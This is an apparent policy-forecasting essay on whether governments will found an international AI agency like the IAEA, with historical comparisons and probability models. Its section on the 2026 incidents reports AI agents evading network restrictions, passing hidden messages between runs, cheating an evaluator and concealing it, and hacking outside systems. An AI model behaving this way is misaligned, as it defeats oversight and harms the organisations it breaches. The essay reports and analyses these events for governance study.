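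Forecasters most often expected an AI incident to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems the next most common answer. Such incidents are poor candidates for pushing governments to act, because investigators would have to separate the AI's role from faulty equipment, human mistakes and the actions of hostile governments.

Experts were gloomier in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, giving 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. But these outcomes can also include the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. Such harms build up over years, and there may never be a particular moment when leaders have to respond.

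### What earlier disasters produced

| Disaster | International response | Delay | New organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, October 1973 | International Energy Agency, November 1974 | 13 months | Yes |
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | No major treaty for years | – | No |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | No |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, April 2009 | Under 7 months | Yes, from an older forum |

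Chernobyl is the obvious comparison for anyone who hopes for an IAEA for AI. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. On 26 September, governments adopted one convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and another on helping each other in an emergency. The first took effect a month later because it needed only three states' consent. Governments moved this fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects by early 1985.

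Both conventions gave extra work to the existing IAEA rather than creating a new organisation. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a broader treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. Even after the worst nuclear accident in history spread fallout across much of Europe, states didn't let international inspectors enforce reactor safety.

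The financial crisis did produce a new body, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. The G20's leaders announced it on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. They built it by enlarging a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999. It has no treaty and its recommendations aren't binding, although members are under a lot of pressure to follow them. Governments could do the same for AI by upgrading the network of national institutes.

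In Bhopal, gas escaped from a pesticide plant run by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and killed thousands of people within days. India and the United States both passed new laws in 1986, but governments founded no international agency for chemical safety. The gas had poisoned people in only one city, and Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

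Chernobyl killed about 30 people in its first months, far fewer than Bhopal, although it probably caused many more deaths later from cancer. The number of immediate deaths therefore seems to matter less than whether other governments feel threatened. This is a reason not to assume that politics changes at the survey's threshold of 50 deaths. An AI accident could kill 60 people in one factory without other governments responding, while a failure that spread through banks in twenty countries might lead to a summit within days, even if it harmed nobody.

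In these four cases, governments mostly responded by using or enlarging existing institutions. The exception was the International Energy Agency, which the United States sponsored. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember disasters that led to new institutions better than those that didn't.

### The incidents of 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the summer's best-documented incident in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel says no human directed the individual steps.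 Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

Other companies had similar problems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test and how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Anthropic also reported incidents involving its own models. Most of the known attacks exposed no personal data.

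These events are a natural experiment that tests the theory. The harm was small, but it crossed borders, at least in the Australian case, and several proposals for an agency were ready, including Chesterman and Hall's.

The UN's scientific panel addressed the question of blame unusually fast, publishing its first thematic brief on 21 September, about two months after the events. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

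The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

The panel made no recommendations, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security and noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is a good argument for an international body that collects incident reports, but a much weaker one for a body that licenses or inspects laboratories.

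Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's account of what went wrong. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected legal liability, which has a long record of making companies behave. Some evidence supports them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

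A careless company can release a badly trained agent, so an incident can be due to both corporate negligence and bad training. But the two explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem is negligence, national courts and regulators can handle most of it, as they did after Bhopal, which gives governments that oppose an international agency a respectable argument against creating one.

### What governments did next

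The US government chose self-regulation. On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to what he calls hoaxes, such as climate change (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report). Three days later, he gathered the heads of technology companies to announce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic signed it. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

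Basu points out that the accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", so it leaves room for tougher measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The administration's actions since then have been much closer to Sacks's view.

American states had reporting laws, but these proved too narrow. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, yet its officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 set a 72-hour deadline but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

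The European Union responded more firmly because it already had a law, the AI Act. On 2 August, days after the Hugging Face attack became known, its AI Office gained the power to demand access to frontier models, although the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The first formal cases could open this month or in January, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

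The date of the EU's new powers had nothing to do with the incidents. Officials already had a law they could use when the incidents occurred, which supports the fourth step of the theory. The most forceful response of 2026 therefore strengthened a regional regulator, which would not count as a new international agency.

The main result between the United States and China was the September agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments had agreed to start AI talks in May, before the public knew about the attacks, so the attacks can't explain why the talks began, though they may explain why the talks turned to notification. The agreement looks a lot like the first convention after Chernobyl, in which states promised to warn each other and kept control of their own reactors.

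Trump rejected global AI rules in Shenzhen in November, but within a day he said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He seems much more willing to accept a bilateral understanding than an international institution.

Twenty other countries and the European Commission went further in September, but only by asking UN members to explore an international institution. Guterres made his one-year request at the Barbados summit in November. The UN's next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is the first scheduled chance for governments to consider either request together.

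It is hard to know how much of this the incidents caused, because in the same months more capable models appeared and laboratory heads called for a slowdown. The harm was small and so was the response, so optimists can reasonably say that a larger harm would produce a larger response. Sceptics reply that the US government was the obstacle, and that it resisted even when the companies themselves were worried.

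### How an incident could make an agency less likely

An incident can also make companies and governments more secretive. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's intrusions, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

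Stricter enforcement could make companies even less willing to report incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to report as little as the law allows. GovAI's brief recommends trial "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. An international agency would have more trouble getting candid reports, because governments would also be hiding incidents from their rivals.

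Governments are also likely to react by asserting national control over AI. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. An AI that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous, but intelligence services would also want it. After his September summit with Xi, Trump said he would "rather not integrate" American AI work with China's because the United States was leading.

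Governments reacted in a similar way after Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons. In 1946 they discussed international control of atomic energy, but the talks failed. In August of that year, the United States also passed a law that stopped its officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

The worst outcome would be a conflict. If an AI agent from a Chinese company shut down part of the American power grid, officials in Washington would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an attack, and they might not believe Beijing's explanation. Forecasters most expect cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, which are also among the easiest events to mistake for hostile acts.

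Covid-19 shows how blame can hinder international cooperation even when a disaster affects everyone. The United States and China spent much of 2020 accusing each other, and Trump's government announced that it would leave the World Health Organization. The organisation's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025.

Fear can also lead rivals to cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came close to starting a nuclear war, and eight months later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, though not to inspections. The crisis led to this agreement because both leaders knew what had nearly happened and neither could blame it on a malfunction in the other's laboratory, as a government might after an AI incident.

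### How much a disaster could add to the odds

The contribution of a major disaster to the forecast is the chance that one happens in time, multiplied by the difference it makes:

Added probability = P(event in time) × [P(agency if event) − P(agency if no event)]

If a major event has a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, and would raise the chance of a regulatory agency from 10 to 30 percent, the possibility of that event adds 1.4 percentage points to the forecast. The 2023 workshop expected the same tripling for American computing limits. If the event would raise the chance of an agency to 60 percent, it would add 3.5 points. If it would lead to secrecy or conflict instead, it would lower the forecast.

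So a forecaster can't defend a figure like 47 percent mainly by expecting a catastrophe. Smaller incidents are much more likely, and more will probably happen before 2030, but the record of 2026 suggests that each one moves governments only slightly. They could still help bring about a body that collects incident reports. Chernobyl's history and the new US-China channel both make such a body more plausible than an inspectorate. If the deadline is the end of 2030, the chance of a major event in time rises to 9 or 10 percent, which on the same assumptions would add about 2 percentage points to the forecast.

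## Combining the factors into one probability, and how far to trust it

Combining mid-range estimates for incidents, diplomacy and each founding route gives about a 98 percent chance that a new intergovernmental AI organisation will be operating before 2030, if any such organisation counts. The chance falls to about 33 percent if, to count, it must have several G7 members, and to 10 percent if it must have powers to inspect or enforce.

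### Two formulas

A major incident either happens or it doesn't, and the overall probability is a weighted average of the two cases:

P(A) = P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)

A is the event that governments establish a new international AI agency by 2030, and I is the event that a major AI incident happens early enough to influence them. P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "if", so P(A|I) is the probability of an agency if the incident happens. P(not I) is 1 − P(I). When an incident is unlikely, the last term, P(A|not I) × P(not I), contributes most of P(A).

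For *n* separate routes to an agency, where route *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This formula assumes that the routes are independent. Suppose that a coalition body has a 20 percent chance, an upgraded network of national institutes 10 percent, and a new UN organ 5 percent. The formula gives a 32 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But all three need support from much the same governments. The table below uses a one-in-four chance that those governments take a strong interest in AI safety, and keeps each route's average chance the same as before.

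| Route | Strong interest (25% likely) | Weak interest (75% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition body | 65% | 5% | 20% |
| Upgraded network | 34% | 2% | 10% |
| UN organ | 17% | 1% | 5% |
| At least one | 81% | 8% | 26% |

The total falls from 32 to 26 percent because the successes cluster. Governments may create two or three bodies when interest is strong, although one is enough to count, and they usually create none when interest is weak.

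Routes can also compete, since governments that have just paid for one AI body may refuse to pay for another. That makes it less likely that two routes will both succeed. If at most one of the three could succeed, the total probability would be the sum of their individual probabilities, 35 percent. Competition probably matters less than the political will the routes share, so the formula for independent routes is more likely to overestimate the total than to underestimate it.

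### A worked example for three definitions

Every input in this example is illustrative. The deadline is the end of 2029, and a body counts once it has its own staff working, even if its treaty still needs ratifications. The first seven inputs assume that no major incident happens.

| Illustrative input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO starts work | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| A coalition with at least three G7 members founds a body | 10% | 20% | 35% |
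| The institutes' network or a US-led forum becomes an organisation | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| The UN General Assembly creates an AI organ | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| The coalition's body can inspect or enforce, if it exists | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The United States and China join a new inspectorate | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| WAICO or a UN organ gains powers to inspect or enforce | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| A major incident happens in time | 4% | 7% | 12% |
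| A body with several G7 members exists, if there is an incident | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| A body with powers exists, if there is an incident | 5% | 25% | 60% |

For a body that can inspect or enforce, the coalition route has a middle value of 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent. The other two routes have 3 and 2 percent. Without an incident, the total is

1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 8.7%

Adding the possibility of an incident gives

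0.07 × 25% + 0.93 × 8.7% ≈ 9.9%

The same steps produce the other results.

| Definition | All inputs low | All inputs middle | All inputs high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new intergovernmental AI organisation | 92% | 98% | Over 99% |
| One with several G7 members | 17% | 33% | 56% |
| One with powers to inspect or enforce | 3% | 10% | 27% |

These results treat the routes as independent. Accounting for the shared political interest in the earlier table lowers the middle figure for a body with G7 members from 33 to 28 percent. A similar correction lowers the figure for a body with powers by less than half a percentage point, because each of the routes to such a body is so unlikely that two would rarely succeed together.

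The outer columns aren't absurd, because a forecaster who is generally too hopeful about governments will err in the same direction on most of the inputs. It would be odd for every input to be too low or too high by chance alone.

Under the broadest definition, the result depends almost entirely on WAICO. For a body with several G7 members, the coalition matters most. Moving that input from low to high, with the others at their middle values, raises the result from 25 to 45 percent. For a body with powers, the most influential input is whether a coalition would give its new organisation any, which moves the result from 8 to 13 percent. The US-China inspectorate matters nearly as much, moving it from 8 to 12.5 percent, while the likelihood of an incident moves it by only about one percentage point.

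If the yearly chance stayed the same, extending the forecast by a year, to the end of 2030, would raise the middle estimates to about 41 percent for a body with G7 members and 13 percent for one with powers.

### Adding uncertainty about the ruling

To forecast the IAEA question, one also has to estimate how Metaculus would rule:

P(yes) = P(S) × jₛ + P(W) × jᵥᵥ

S is a future in which a body with powers to inspect or enforce exists. W is a future in which governments have founded only weaker AI organisations. Each *j* is the chance that Metaculus would resolve the question as yes in that future. A future with no new organisation adds nothing to the probability.

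The middle column gives S about 10 percent and W about 88 percent. Suppose a strong body has a 95 percent chance of counting as a new agency, which leaves some room for a dispute over the date, and a weak one has a 10 percent chance. The forecast is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.10, or about 18 percent. It falls to 11 percent if weak bodies have a 2 percent chance of counting, and rises to 45 percent if they have a 40 percent chance.

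This input moves the answer by 34 points, far more than any of the others. To defend the June community prediction of 47 percent with these inputs, someone would have to believe that a weak AI organisation has about a 43 percent chance of counting as a regulatory agency "like IAEA", which is hard to reconcile with the word "regulatory".

Precise wording can mislead forecasters too. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) points out that detailed criteria often require several things to be true at once, which should lower the probability, but the detail can make the event seem more likely. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found an example in sports betting on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, where bets that pay only if several results all happen cost more than the product of the separate prices. Someone who pictures a chain of events leading to an inspectorate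 may overestimate its probability in the same way, so it helps to write down the probability of each step and multiply them.

However, multiplying the probabilities gives too low a number if the forecaster forgets that success at one step can make the next more likely. If the US and China have signed an agreement, they have shown that they can overcome distrust, so the chance of the next step should be higher than it looks today.

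### Accuracy several years ahead

There is little evidence on how well people forecast this far ahead. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, looked for old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. The most relevant study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts that specialists and other educated people made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would have their borders changed.

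Nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise didn't help. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. All these scores are less impressive than they look, because the events were rare and anyone who mostly answered "no" would have done fairly well.

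Forecasting a new AI agency seems closer to the questions about borders than to those about nuclear programs. Specialists can follow a country's reactors and enrichment plants for years, but an agency depends on political bargains that can change in a few weeks, as US-China talks did in 2026.

Forecasters in the study overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though specialists did so less than the others. They underestimated border changes, but that error was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts. The study therefore doesn't show a general tendency to expect too much or too little change. One result is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions of unusual events. When non-specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for specialists.

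Tetlock and colleagues also tested how changing disputed outcomes affected the scores. Counting India as a declared nuclear power ten years earlier left the five-year scores unchanged, because it was one case among many. But for someone who forecasts only the IAEA question, a single disputed ruling would decide the whole score.

The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. The researchers had also tried to give them "a sporting chance" by choosing subjects that move slowly, unlike AI policy in 2026.

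*How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, fp21's review of more than a hundred books and articles, found that training in base rates improves forecasting accuracy. In two of the studies it covers, the average of a statistical forecast and an expert's adjusted one was more accurate than either alone. That supports keeping both the hazard-rate estimates (9 to 17 percent for a treaty in force) and the worked example's estimate (10 percent for a body with powers).

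### Metaculus on AI and distant questions

Metaculus has a good overall record, but its community did worse on AI questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the most detailed outside analysis, used data from March 2023 and found an average Brier score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on AI questions. Giving every AI question a probability of about 37 percent, the share that had turned out yes, would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community, though nobody could have known that share in advance.

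Only about 50 AI questions had resolved, so the result may not last. Metaculus' own weighted forecast scored 0.168 using the same users' answers, so those answers contained useful information that the community prediction didn't capture.

Only eight questions had a community prediction from five years before they resolved, so there was hardly any record for distant questions. niplav, a pseudonymous analyst, found that forecasts made long before an answer is known are generally less accurate, but that long-range questions as a group receive more accurate forecasts than short-range ones. This is probably because many long-range questions are about very unlikely events, so the higher accuracy is no reason to expect an accurate forecast on a question near 50 percent.

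AI policy questions are also hard to write. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to ask whether AI companies would break their safety promises, but promises such as making theft of a model "unlikely" were too vague to judge. The essay expresses doubt that superforecasters' skills carry over to the AI questions that matter most for policy.

Forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In late 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054, but it took less than two years.

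Raising the odds of an agency by the same margin would be a mistake. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compared predictions by some of the most successful AI forecasters and found that the technical ones were mostly accurate, while the political and geopolitical ones mostly weren't. In one well-known scenario, China centralised its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete.

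### What AI forecasters add

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, several were statistically tied with superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

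The ForecastBench comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and covered different questions. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the baseline is old. On questions taken from prediction markets, the systems can also see the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster, human or AI, had clearly beaten the price it was given. An AI shown 47 percent for the IAEA question may simply stay near that figure.

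The worked example needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an agency if there is a disaster. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year ago, AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

In July, Alexander asked two commercial systems about a US-China treaty that would slow AI and use cryptography to verify what data centres were doing. One gave it a 1 percent chance and the other 2.2 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which doesn't give a deadline for the treaty. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, thought the question might be too unusual for the systems. He may be right, but their answers are closer to the low odds of an inspectorate than to the community's 47 percent for an agency.

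### Weak incentives and few forecasters

Forecasters won't learn how accurate they were on the IAEA question until 2030. Traders on a market also give up the interest their money could earn in the meantime. Suppose an agency contract trades at 47 and a trader thinks the true chance is 40 percent. A "no" contract costs 53, and the trader expects it to pay 60 on average, a gain of 13 percent. Over 37 months, that is about 4 percent a year, no better than many savings accounts. Unless the market pays interest, an error of seven points can persist because traders gain too little by correcting it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) therefore predicts less trading and larger errors in markets on distant events.

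Metaculus users don't tie up money in a forecast, but they do spend time on it. If they spend an hour studying treaty law for this question, they have to wait three years to get a score and learn from the result, compared with a month or so for a question that resolves next month. Feedback improves forecasters, and they won't get any on this question before it closes.

Market prices long before an event also tend to stay too close to 50 percent. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found this pattern in political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, another real-money exchange. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it settled corresponded to about an 83 percent chance. The strongest correction in the study amounts to raising the odds to the power 1.83. It would lower the June forecast for an agency only slightly, from 47 percent to about 45, but would cut the June forecast for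 a signed US-China treaty from 12 percent to under 3. Metaculus isn't a market, so a correction of this size may not apply to its forecasts. Still, the pattern is a reason to suspect that 12 percent is too high. The small change to the 47 percent isn't evidence that it's accurate, because the correction barely moves any forecast near 50.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only a very weak link between more forecasters and better accuracy, and the IAEA question's 87 forecasters are almost exactly the average for the site. Because recent forecasts count for more, those 87 are only about as statistically precise as 30 equally weighted ones. If individual forecasts are still as spread out as they were in 2024, a different random group of users would typically produce a figure about seven points higher or lower. A five-point change in the community prediction is therefore not a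 reason to change one's mind.

### Signs to watch

The updates below are rough judgments, in percentage points, applied to the middle figures of 33 percent for a body with several G7 members and 10 percent for one with powers to inspect or enforce. They shouldn't be added together, because several of these events would have the same cause.

A forecaster must also lower the estimate when an event that would have raised it doesn't happen. If the event had a 20 percent chance of happening and would have added eight points, the forecaster should subtract two when it doesn't happen. If the yearly chance is constant, a year without progress would reduce the 10 percent estimate to about 7 percent.

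| When | Sign | Several G7 members | Powers to inspect or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi give the AI alert channel a permanent joint staff | No change | +1 |
| January 2027 | The US-China trade truce lapses | +1 | −1 |
| By the end of February 2027 | Formal talks on an inspectorate open with both the US and China | +5 | +15 |
| First half of 2027 | Two more states ratify WAICO's agreement | No change | No change |
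| May 2027 | States at the UN Dialogue in New York agree to negotiate an AI institution | +10 | +3 |
| October 2027 | No treaty talks on any AI body have opened | −5 | −3 |
| November 2027 | Governments finish the framework Guterres requested and name a new body to oversee it | +10 | +2 |
| During 2028 | G7 leaders announce an AI organisation with its own staff and budget | +50 | +3 |
| November 2028 | A candidate who campaigned for an international agency wins the US presidency | +3 | +3 |
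| End of 2028 | No government is negotiating a new AI body | −25 | −8 |
| Any time before the end of 2028 | A major incident crosses borders and investigators clearly blame AI | +20 | +15 |

For the IAEA question, a clarification from Metaculus could outweigh everything in the table. If its administrators said that an organisation without binding powers could count, the forecast should rise above 90 percent as soon as WAICO looked likely to qualify. If they said that only an organisation with inspection or enforcement powers would count, the forecast should fall to about 10 percent.
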